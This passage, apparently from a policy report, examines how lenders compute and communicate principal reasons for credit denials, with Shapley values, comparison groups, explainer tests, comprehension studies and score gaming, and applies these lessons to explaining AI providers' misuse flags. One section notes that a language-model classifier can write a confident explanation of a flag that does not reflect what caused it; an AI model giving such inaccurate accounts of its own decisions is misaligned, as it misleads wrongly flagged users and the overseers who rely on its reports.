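Many machine-learned credit models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of one factor can depend on the others. High utilisation might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one. Utilisation then has no fixed number of points, so the lender needs another way to divide the shortfall among the factors.

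The usual answer is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort. The lender starts with a reference person, such as an applicant who was approved, and changes that person's factors one at a time into those of the rejected applicant. After each change, the lender notes how far the predicted risk moved. Because the size of each movement depends on what has already changed, the lender repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For factor *j* out of *n* factors, the formula is

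φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output for a person who has the rejected applicant's values on the factors in *S* and the reference person's values on the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* change before *j*. The Shapley values always add up to the whole gap between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference person.

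In a scorecard, the factors don't interact, so the order in which they are considered makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the number of points the applicant lost on it against the reference. The comparison with people who just passed, in the table above, is therefore a Shapley calculation.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which the order of changing the factors matters. Risk is in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquencies add 3 and inquiries 2.5, whatever else is in the file. History contributes 0 if it changes before utilisation and 4 if it changes after, so its average is 2. Utilisation also averages 2. A notice giving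 two reasons based on these averages would therefore name delinquencies and inquiries.

Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Congress required reasons partly so that applicants could correct errors, but this notice would not help them correct this one, even though the lender calculated the reasons accurately.

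Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not fix this. Suppose the model applies a penalty if the applicant has either of two problems, and this applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing each alone would suggest that neither mattered. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing a joint effect involves a judgement about what the notice is for, and that neither the mathematics nor the commentary on Regulation B provides it.

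### The choice of reference

A Shapley calculation also needs a reference person, and choosing one is the same problem as choosing a column in the scorecard table. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for writing notices that allows several references, and the bank later sought a patent for it. The researchers' example uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone much closer to the cut-off, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it.

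Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters. In each of five runs, they simulated 300,000 credit files using their own formula for default risk, so they knew the right answer for every applicant. They trained a tree-based model on part of the data, set it to decline the riskiest 20%, and calculated Shapley values for 400 declined applicants per run. They compared each of these applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the applicant.

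In this simulation, switching between these two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, changed it for only about 7%.

In the most extreme case, the applicant had one account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The randomly chosen group also used an average of 53% of their limits, so card use counted very slightly in the applicant's favour and delinquency was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments and still passed, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card use contributed 1.14 to the gap and delinquency 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because changing the comparison group made such a large difference, and the difference was smaller in most cases.

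### Correlated factors

Many of the factors in a credit file contain nearly the same information. Utilisation is balance divided by limit, so changing one of these three while holding the other two fixed describes a borrower who couldn't exist, and the model's output for that borrower means little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block and changing them together. The result is vaguer, because a large value for "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

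Correlation can also split one reason across several factors. If a model has separate factors for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, late payments might be the applicant's biggest problem even though none of the three factors makes the top four. Lenders usually deal with this by grouping related factors before they choose a reason code, so someone at the lender again has to decide which factors belong together.

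### Testing the tools

The largest public test of explanation tools on credit models comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built four models from credit bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. Two were simple (a logistic regression and a small neural network), and two used hundreds of factors (a tree-based model and a larger neural network). They treated applicants with a predicted chance of default above 10% as rejected, selected 3,000 of them, and used the tools to produce four reasons for each rejection.

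Five companies supplied reasons, and the research team added four open-source versions. Six of the nine entries used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, since calculating them exactly for hundreds of factors would take too long. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for inputs similar to one applicant's and derives the reasons from that formula. Some entries ranked factors by how strongly they pushed towards rejection, while others ranked them by the size of their effect regardless of direction, and so could list a factor that had helped the applicant.

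Nobody knew the true reasons for a rejection, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named factors. If those factors had driven the decision, the model should usually reject the match too. In the second, they improved the four factors and checked how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives average results for the two complex models.

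| How the four factors were chosen | Matched applicants the model accepted | Rejected applicants approved after the four factors improved |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by push towards rejection | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did well on both tests when ranked by direction. LIME was barely better than choosing at random, and improving its four factors slightly raised the predicted risk on average. LIME did better on the logistic regression, where 18% of its matches were accepted, compared with 27% for random choice. This makes sense because LIME's linear approximation should suit a nearly linear model.

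Even good tools gave different reasons for the same applicant. For the complex models, two of the better SHAP entries shared an average of only 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME entries shared 0.3. Some of the disagreement arose because tools picked different but nearly identical factors. When Blattner and colleagues grouped factors by the kind of information they carried, the SHAP average rose to about 2.3. Two lenders with identical models and respectable tools could still send the same person noticeably different letters.

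The same tool also gave different reasons for different models, which overlapped by at most 30%. It isn't clear that this is a fault. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats consistent rankings as vital for notices and audits. Blattner and colleagues are more cautious, since two models may have learned different patterns and a notice should describe the model that made the decision.

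The 13% in the table is also low because, with hundreds of factors, each one has a small influence, and four of them rarely account for a rejection. In another test, the researchers asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per person, and 80% of applicants would then have passed. For the neural network with hundreds of factors, they suggested 137, and only 27% would have passed. About 43% of those changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

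The study's researchers couldn't test how well lenders translate technical factors into the reason codes used in real notices, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some factors. That translation must lose some information, since it reduces a model with hundreds of factors to four short phrases. The companion summary, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), concludes that some techniques are reliable but none performed best on every regulatory task.

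### When is a reason faithful?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved on a particular input. An explanation can be plausible or helpful without being faithful. For example, a lender could send a sensible letter about high balances when the applicant's postcode had actually lowered the score.

Faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues compared existing tests and proved that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, checks whether the model still reaches the same result with only the named factors, while another, comprehensiveness, checks whether the result changes without them.

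The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can conflict when a score applies a single penalty for having either of two problems. If an applicant has both, a notice that names only one passes the sufficiency test, because that problem alone triggers the penalty, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the penalty remains when that problem is removed. A lender could truthfully report that its reasons passed one faithfulness test and leave out that they failed another.

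Shanklin and colleagues therefore want lenders to publish the test they used and justify it by the purpose of the notice. This is sensible, but Congress had several purposes for the notice, and they can require different reasons.

### What principal reasons take for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare the principal reasons in credit notices with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. They object that both single out a few factors and depend on assumptions that lenders rarely state.

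One assumption behind these reasons is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told that their income was too low might find a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment to zero and could lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise would improve both factors. The notice doesn't include this information because it treats each factor separately.

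Another assumption is that the lender can compare factors measured in different units. To decide whether an applicant's income or time in a job is further from the norm, a lender has to put dollars and years on the same scale, which it usually derives from its own data. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different reasons. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for that applicant to earn the extra money or stay in the job another year.

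Reasons also don't cover how acting on them could affect the rest of a person's life. Someone who stays in a job to increase their length of employment may miss out on a new one with better health insurance.

Lenders retrain their models regularly, yet they assume that the model is stable. They also assume that increasing a favourable factor always helps, but a model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. In that case, "length of employment" doesn't tell applicants whether they had too few years or too many. Lenders also assume that the only outcomes are yes and no, but the decision may also concern the interest rate, and what an applicant must do to get an expensive loan can differ from what they must do to get a cheap one.

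Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power lenders have, because the law leaves them a lot of room to choose which reasons to show. The results on comparison groups support this concern. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could look for a defensible reference group that moves an awkward factor from fourth place to fifth, and the applicant would have no way to tell. Showing more reasons would limit this power but reveal more of the model, which lenders resist on commercial grounds and AI providers on security grounds.

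Much of this criticism is about reasons as advice, so it applies less to someone who needs to correct a mistake, such as a wrongly flagged AI user. The main danger for that person is that the provider omits or misstates the factor that mattered.

### From credit models to misuse detectors

A credit model has named inputs, such as income and utilisation, whereas a classifier that screens requests to an AI model reads text, which has no ready-made factors to list. The provider can accurately report the category the classifier assigns, such as cyber harm, because that is the classifier's own output. But the category is closer to the score than to a reason, as Helton's error message showed.

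If the classifier is itself a language model, the provider can easily ask it to write a sentence explaining the flag. That sentence looks like a principal reason, but it may not be one, because nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the decision. If a model writes out its reasoning before choosing a category, the reasoning probably has some influence on the choice, but it can still omit something important. A confident, wrong explanation could be worse for an innocent user than no explanation, because the user would spend the appeal rebutting the wrong point.

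A provider can test such an explanation with the methods researchers use on credit models. If the explanation cites one passage, the provider can rerun the classifier without that passage, then on that passage alone. Anthropic could have rerun Helton's question without the request for "interesting patterns" and then without the git hooks. If only one version had passed, that would have been good evidence about the cause.

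Removing one passage at a time has the same weaknesses here as in credit. A request to scan for open ports and the address of a company's server might each be harmless alone but trigger a flag together. A long conversation might contain five code samples, any one of which is enough to trigger a flag, so removing one changes nothing. Shapley values handle such cases better, but trying every combination of ten passages takes 1,024 runs of the classifier, which is too many for every blocked request, though perhaps not for an appeal against a ban. Text with pieces cut out can also differ from the text the classifier was trained on, which can make the results misleading.

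The provider would need a comparison group as well. Compared with ordinary users, a penetration tester's account stands out because it is full of exploits, but that is true of nearly every penetration tester, so it wouldn't help this one understand the restriction. A comparison with security professionals whose accounts narrowly avoided a flag would show what was different about this account, such as automated scans of thousands of addresses. That reason would be more useful and fairer, but the provider would have to know which users are security professionals.

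Flags on whole accounts look more like credit scores. If a provider simply counts strikes, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, it can explain the total exactly by giving the number of flagged requests, their dates and their subjects. Any errors in the individual flags would carry over into the total, so a user would need to see the list of flagged requests to challenge it.

Giving specific reasons is harder when a learned model combines many weak signals, such as login locations, the timing of requests and similarities to banned accounts. Suppose 30 signals each add 0.2 to the log odds of misuse, for a total of 6. Any four would account for only 13% of the total, and naming only those would mislead the user about why the provider acted. Grouping the signals might help. If 12 concern the subject of requests, ten concern logins and eight concern volume, three reasons would cover all 30. But a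 reason as broad as "unusual login activity" is hard to dispute, and the user might not guess that the cause was a work trip or a shared office connection.

All of these methods require records. Lenders must generally keep the information used in a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. Detectors and thresholds change often, so a provider that wants to explain a ban based on six months of strikes would have to store which version of the detector produced each strike and what triggered it. Otherwise, the provider could only run its current detector on the old conversations and report reasons that might have played no part in the ban.

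## Do people understand the reasons they are given?

Even if a lender identifies its reasons correctly, they help an applicant only if the applicant receives the notice, reads it, understands the reasons and can act on them. Someone might throw the letter away as junk mail, or think "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" refers to phone calls to the bank. Someone else might understand that the problem is an old bankruptcy but be unable to do anything except wait.

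Researchers often don't separate understanding a reason from believing that one understands it or changing one's behaviour. They may treat people's own ratings of how well they understood an explanation as a measure of understanding, or assume that people who changed their behaviour understood the reason for it.

### Denial letters

There is little direct evidence on how well applicants understand denial letters, although US lenders have had to give reasons for fifty years. The CFPB has tested other notices. It had researchers interview 30 people about draft debt-collection notices, covering the details of the debt, the demand for payment and the list of consumer rights. The agency's *Disclosure Testing Report* describes how its contractor tested notices about lenders taking payments from bank accounts, holding two rounds of interviews and revising the samples in between to fix comprehension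 problems. The CFPB doesn't appear to have published a similar test of denial letters.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau held an online event in October 2020 at which teams from the financial industry designed better electronic denial notices. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, some teams wanted to tell applicants how to improve their chances next time. Others suggested chatbots, customised videos and links to consumer resources. These ideas are not evidence of how people read existing notices.

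*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) mentions analysts who consider denial notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. They may well be right, since a lender can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. But their judgement doesn't establish how many readers misunderstand the notices or which reasons confuse people most.

Congress wanted credit notices to educate applicants, and Shanklin and colleagues take this to mean that people must be able to tell from the notice what went wrong. Nobody seems to know how often current notices meet that standard. An AI provider that copied the credit format would be adopting a well-established legal duty, but nobody has shown that the wording works.

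### Receiving and reading

Better figures on whether people notice a decision at all come from Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities that volunteers moderate. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues sampled recent posts from randomly chosen communities, waited at least three hours for moderators to act, and messaged the people whose posts had been removed. About 8% replied, giving 907 usable responses.

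Of these respondents, 41.8% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers' message arrived. Only 39.7% said the moderators had given them an explanation. Reddit didn't notify authors automatically at the time, and a removed post stayed visible on the author's own profile, so authors could easily miss that nobody else could see it.

Users don't have this problem when an AI provider blocks their request, because they can see the refusal. The Reddit result is more relevant to silent restrictions, such as the Codex rerouting that users discovered in their logs. The exact percentage may not carry over, since most respondents were male and under 25, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

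Reading is harder to measure because researchers often have to rely on what people tell them. Among respondents who had noticed that the community posted rules, 67% said they had read them just before posting. Those who had read the rules were less likely to think the removal was fair. Some complained that they had followed the rules and lost the post anyway. A security researcher who has checked a provider's usage policy before starting work may well react the same way to a notice that only links to the policy.

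### Understanding

In the Reddit survey, 231 of the 360 people who received an explanation (64%) said it told them something new. They made up only a quarter of all respondents. In the open-ended answers, 37% of participants wrote that they weren't clear why moderators had removed the post.

People who learned something new from the explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. It made no detectable difference whether a person or a bot sent the explanation. Jhaver and colleagues didn't judge whether each removal was correct, so some people who complained that they had no idea what they did wrong may have done nothing wrong. Users whom an AI provider restricts by mistake would be in the same position, and a clearer statement of the rule would not help them much.

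Laboratory studies more directly compare kinds of explanation, including main factors like those in a denial letter, counterfactuals, and case-based explanations, which refer to what happened to other people.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group received no explanation, and another received scores for the importance of each feature of the house. The other two groups received counterfactuals, one with single values and the other with ranges. For example, a participant might learn that the model would have predicted a higher price if the house had measured 120 square metres, or between 115 and 140.

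In the first task, participants could see the model's prediction and any explanation they were given. People who saw ranges estimated the true price significantly better than people who saw no explanation. The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the differences between the three formats. In the second task, participants saw only the details of a house and guessed what the model would predict. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this.

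In the third task, participants chose between making their own estimate and leaving it to the model. The range group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve understanding of the model, but the results also fit another explanation. Participants made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so ranges could have improved their estimates by persuading them to rely on the model, even if they learned nothing about how it worked. Explanations didn't help on the second task, which is the closest to the situation of a flagged AI user, who needs to predict how the detector will treat the next request.

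People can also make better decisions with explanations they find harder to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with various kinds of AI assistance. They found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but counterfactuals improved the overall accuracy of their decisions. Explanations based on the main features, the nearest equivalent to principal reasons, didn't improve accuracy. However, the participants acted as loan officers, deciding whether the model was right about someone else, whereas a rejected applicant has to work out what to fix or dispute.

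Preferences also depend on the situation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants ranked counterfactuals second to last overall for being sufficient and understandable, but they were among the most popular explanations for a refused loan. Explanations based on other people's cases did poorly overall. Perhaps people who are refused something want to know what would have changed the decision, while people receiving medical advice want to know whether it is sound.

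In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactual explanations, and their satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether they trusted the explanation. In a loan approval game described in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), players who could explore counterfactuals interactively reported more trust and understanding than those who saw static explanations, though this sometimes took more mental effort. Experts tended to prefer technical detail, and novices preferred stories and examples.

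Trust can rise even when people don't feel they understand the system any better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared explanations of an optimisation system in pictures, rules and ordinary language. All three raised total scores on a trust questionnaire, but scores on the questions about understanding and predictability didn't improve significantly.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts meant to explain AI decisions, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust, but it may have reassured them without helping them understand the charts. An AI provider could probably raise its satisfaction scores by having a model write a fluent paragraph about each ban, without making wrongly banned users any better able to contest the decision.

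### Acting on a reason

A person can understand the reason they were given and still do the wrong thing because there were other reasons they weren't told. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations that language models wrote for denied requests, using invented cases under software access rules and US federal eligibility rules. It warns that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and fail again, losing time and benefits. It recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions give every reason, or at least mention that more than one applies. The readers in its experiment were also language models, so it is weak evidence of what a real applicant would do.

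An incomplete reason could waste a flagged AI user's time and lead to further flags. For example, three parts of a request might each be enough to trigger the classifier, while the provider identifies only one. A user who removes that part and tries again in good faith would be flagged again. If the provider counts flagged requests against the account, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, the second attempt could bring the user closer to a heavier restriction.

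The largest experiment on credit behaviour tested scores instead of reasons. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The treatment group received messages that their FICO score, a widely used US credit score, was available to view. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019), describes these messages as quarterly emails about logging on to the website of the lender Sallie Mae.

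The emails significantly reduced late payments and raised credit scores. Recipients were also less likely to overestimate their own score. The average gain was only 0.7 points on a scale from 300 to 850, but the news site Quartz reports a gain of 8.2 points for borrowers who looked at their score. If the whole effect came from those borrowers, the emails led only about one recipient in twelve to look. Versions of the email with more information about credit scores or other people's behaviour did no better than the basic text.

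This was a field experiment with a comparison group, so it is good evidence that the messages changed behaviour, but it doesn't show that borrowers understood what determined their scores. Some may have paid on time because an email reminded them of their loan, or because their score was lower than they expected. Also, no lender had just turned them down, and regular emails are quite different from a single denial letter.

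Messages of this kind don't always help. *Nudging credit scores in the field*, a study of text reminders in the United States, found that people with middling scores had better payment patterns but no change in their scores. People who started with high scores ended up with lower ones because more of their accounts went to collection.

### What people do after a platform explains itself

Research on online platforms comes closer to showing how a specific reason affects later behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining a removal lowered the odds that moderators would remove the same person's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that have to send millions of notices.

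However, moderators decide when to explain. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules or more careful members, and a regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured. A newer Reddit study, summarised by the University of Florida, similarly found that removals were followed by fewer violations and better posts, and that the effect was stronger when users received explanations or guidelines.

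Other people can learn from an explanation too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large communities to compare users who had seen someone else's removal explanation with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen one went on to post more. AI providers send their notices privately, so they would get this benefit only if they published examples.

A much larger study suggests that users respond differently depending on the type of violation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation messages from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each user was to withdraw from posting, to resist (meaning that moderators kept removing a high share of their posts), or to comply by doing neither. Every case involved a message, so the study can compare kinds of messages but can't show whether sending one is better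 than sending none.

The average probability of compliance was 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Users complied more and withdrew less after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators or shared team accounts. Withdrawal was highest after messages from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users can't tell whether a person or a machine is behind such an account and feel that an appeal is impossible, but the researchers didn't ask any users. If this explanation is right, an AI provider should make clear whether a person made the decision.

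Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, most strongly for harmful content and poor-quality posts. Messages with more logical argument were associated with less resistance for formatting violations, where there is a clear rule to follow, but with more resistance for problems with the account itself.

This is only weak evidence that a provider should keep its notices to suspected attackers short. Moderators may write their longest messages to the people who cause the most trouble, and only 33 of the 480 interactions the researchers tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. About half of the messages concerned account issues, such as a new account or too little karma (Reddit's reputation score). Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content, the category closest to misuse of an AI model.

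Fewer later removals could mean either that users who receive explanations accept the rules or that they find ways around them. Zhou and colleagues note that it isn't clear from earlier research which is happening.

The number of flags that follow a notice is a misleading measure of its success when users were wrongly flagged. A provider using it would count a security professional as resisting if they continued authorised work that kept triggering the detector, and as complying if they abandoned that work and used the model for something else. The notice would therefore appear successful when it had stopped authorised work.

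Researchers have tested silent restrictions more rigorously. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filters made offensive content less visible, but the people who wrote it were not told. Users visited, read and posted as much as before, and wrote just as much offensive content.

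The paper's explanation is that people usually get a message when their post is removed but not when it is filtered, so filtering gives them no reason to change. It predicts that telling people their posts were filtered would reduce offensive content, but the trials didn't test this. If the result carries over to AI services, a provider that quietly weakens its answers can limit what a malicious user gets from the model, but it shouldn't expect that user to stop trying.

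## Do borrowers use the reasons to game the score?

Some borrowers raise their credit scores without becoming any safer to lend to, but there is little sign that they learned how from denial notices. Companies and websites spread the best-known tricks, and lenders had been giving reasons for about thirty years before the best-documented trick became a business. A notice can still point an applicant to a factor worth manipulating. Whether this harms the lender depends on why the factor predicts repayment and how easily people can change it.

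### Improvement and gaming

Suppose a lender turns someone down for high card utilisation. The applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, a utilisation of 80%. Paying off $3,000 would lower it to 20%. Opening new cards with limits totalling $15,000 would do the same without reducing the debt.

Paying off the debt is improvement because it makes the applicant a better risk, whereas opening the cards is gaming. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate but not the characteristic the estimate is meant to measure. If an insurer rewards customers for the steps their fitness trackers record, a customer who takes up running has improved, while one who straps the tracker to a dog has gamed the system.

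Sometimes nobody can tell whether a reason will encourage applicants to become safer borrowers or only to look safer. Imagine a lender finds that 10% of borrowers without regular savings default, compared with 4% of those who save every month, and starts giving "no regular savings" as a reason for rejection. Savings may help people keep up their payments in a bad month, in which case a rejected applicant who starts saving becomes safer. But organised people may simply tend both to save and to repay. The applicant who starts saving would then still have a 10% chance of default, while the lender's model put it at 4%. In both cases, the applicant would have responded to the notice in good faith.

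Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, say a rule encourages improvement if the average outcome rises after people respond to it, and encourages gaming otherwise, whatever people intended. They prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. Lenders' records mostly show which factors go together with repayment rather than which ones cause it, so a lender may not know whether its own reasons are good advice.

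A factor doesn't have to cause repayment to be useful, though, as long as the easiest way to change it also makes borrowers more likely to repay. A long record of on-time payments may be only a symptom of orderly finances, but most people can't build one without putting their finances in order.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

In the United States, a cardholder can add an authorised user, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history, including the years before that person was added, then usually appears on their credit file. Regulation B requires lenders to consider these accounts for spouses, because women had struggled to get credit when joint accounts were reported only in their husbands' names. Since lenders generally didn't tell the credit bureaus which authorised users were spouses, scoring companies treated all authorised users alike.

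In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice called piggybacking. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000 and that an account holder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer received neither a card nor the account number.

Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much this could help. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added one excellent account to each, opened in 1987 with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model they had built to resemble commercial ones. The model ranks people from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five FICO points. Subprime borrowers are those in the lowest band of scores.

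| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved up a band or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

The trick therefore worked best for people with little credit history and much less well for people with a bad one. A gain of 22 points is equivalent to about 110 points on the FICO scale, enough to change what many borrowers would pay for a mortgage. But the simulated account was close to the best anyone could rent, so real gains may have been smaller. Avery and colleagues also couldn't measure how many people bought places, because credit records don't distinguish buyers from relatives.

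Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight. According to insideARM, a news site for the debt collection industry, when lenders became worried, the credit bureau Equifax pointed out that neither VantageScore, a rival score, nor Equifax's own Risk Score 3.0 had ever counted these accounts.

When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without authorised-user accounts, its overall accuracy barely changed, but it became noticeably worse at judging people with two or fewer accounts of their own. Authorised users in that group lost about five points on average, though most were presumably relatives who hadn't paid to be added to an account.

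Denial notices probably contributed little to piggybacking. A lender might have given applicants a motive by telling them that their credit file was too thin, but the notice wouldn't have included instructions for paying to be added to a stranger's account. Intermediaries advertised the service, newspapers covered it, and consumer-education pages such as SavvyMoney's *What is Credit Piggybacking?* explain the family version. The loophole came from a rule meant to protect wives and from the way lenders reported accounts.

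### Other ways to raise a score

Card issuers typically report balances to the bureaus once a month. Someone who pays just before the reporting date appears to use little credit, however much they spend. An applicant given high utilisation as a reason might start doing this, but they would have to learn about the reporting date elsewhere. Paying early isn't always harmful gaming, because it may remove a misleading sign of debt for someone who pays in full every month.

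Bambauer and Zarsky describe similar behaviour among people who plan to buy a home and start using and paying off credit cards only because lenders will look at the record. They also mention customers who pay cash for alcohol so that the purchase doesn't affect their card's interest rate. They write that such tips tend to appear on specialist websites or deep in the trade press.

Mass disputes have a closer connection to the notice, because the FCRA disclosure tells applicants that they can see their file and challenge it. Under the FCRA, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry and must delete anything it can't verify. Some credit-repair firms exploit this by disputing accurate entries in bulk, hoping that a few will go unverified. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that people can abuse rights to see and correct their data, although they consider the FCRA's version carefully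 designed to limit this. But the abuse relies on the dispute process, so lenders wouldn't prevent it by withholding reasons. Removing the process would leave applicants with no way to get a stranger's debt off their file.

Other fraudsters build credit files for people who don't exist, often by combining real and made-up personal details. *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary page from the identity-checking software company Microblink, describes how they buy authorised-user places to avoid waiting years for the file to mature. Microblink has a commercial interest in the problem and gives no figures, but the method fits the Federal Reserve results, in which the newest files gained most. Such a fraudster would learn nothing new from a denial for "no credit file".

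In these cases, a notice may identify what to target, but people learn how to game the score elsewhere. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue more generally in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when much about the algorithm is public. Reasons might still sometimes help people game a score, and a study that followed rejected applicants to find out would be valuable.

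### When disclosure helps the lender

The theory of strategic classification studies how people respond to a decision rule and how its designer should plan for that. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because children from those homes tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books.

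In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* then changes them to whatever *y* maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c* is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes their features whenever the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. Otherwise they stay as they are.

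In an invented example, a loan is worth $400 to each applicant, and applicants can use tricks to raise their scores for $20 a point. An applicant will then buy up to 20 points, but only if that is enough to pass. The lender wants to approve people who would score at least 180 without tricks.

| Lender's pass mark | What applicants think it is | Honest scores that get approved |
|---|---|---|
| 180, secret | No idea, so nobody games | 180 and above |
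| 180, public | 180 | Above 160 |
| 200, public | 200 | Above 180 |
| 200, secret | 199 | 200 and above |

If a lender publishes a pass mark of 180, applicants who score up to 20 points below it can get loans the lender wanted to refuse them. A lender that expects this can publish a mark of 200 instead, and its decisions will be almost exactly those it originally wanted. But an honest applicant who scores 185 then has to spend $300 on tricks to get a loan they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost of this kind to qualified people the social burden.

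Secrecy works well in the first row because nobody knows anything about the rules. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this can last, since rules leak and outsiders can learn about them from past decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to OpenSCHUFA, a project that tried to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score.

The last row shows what can happen when people get a secret cutoff wrong by one point. Everyone with an honest score above 179 who can afford it buys their way to 199 and just misses the cutoff, so the lender rejects every qualified applicant between 180 and 200. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the lender's extra errors the price of opacity. It shows that they can be large, including in tests on loan data, though in some cases secrecy reduces errors instead. In the loan tests, the harm fell disproportionately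 on people with few social connections, who had fewer others to learn from.

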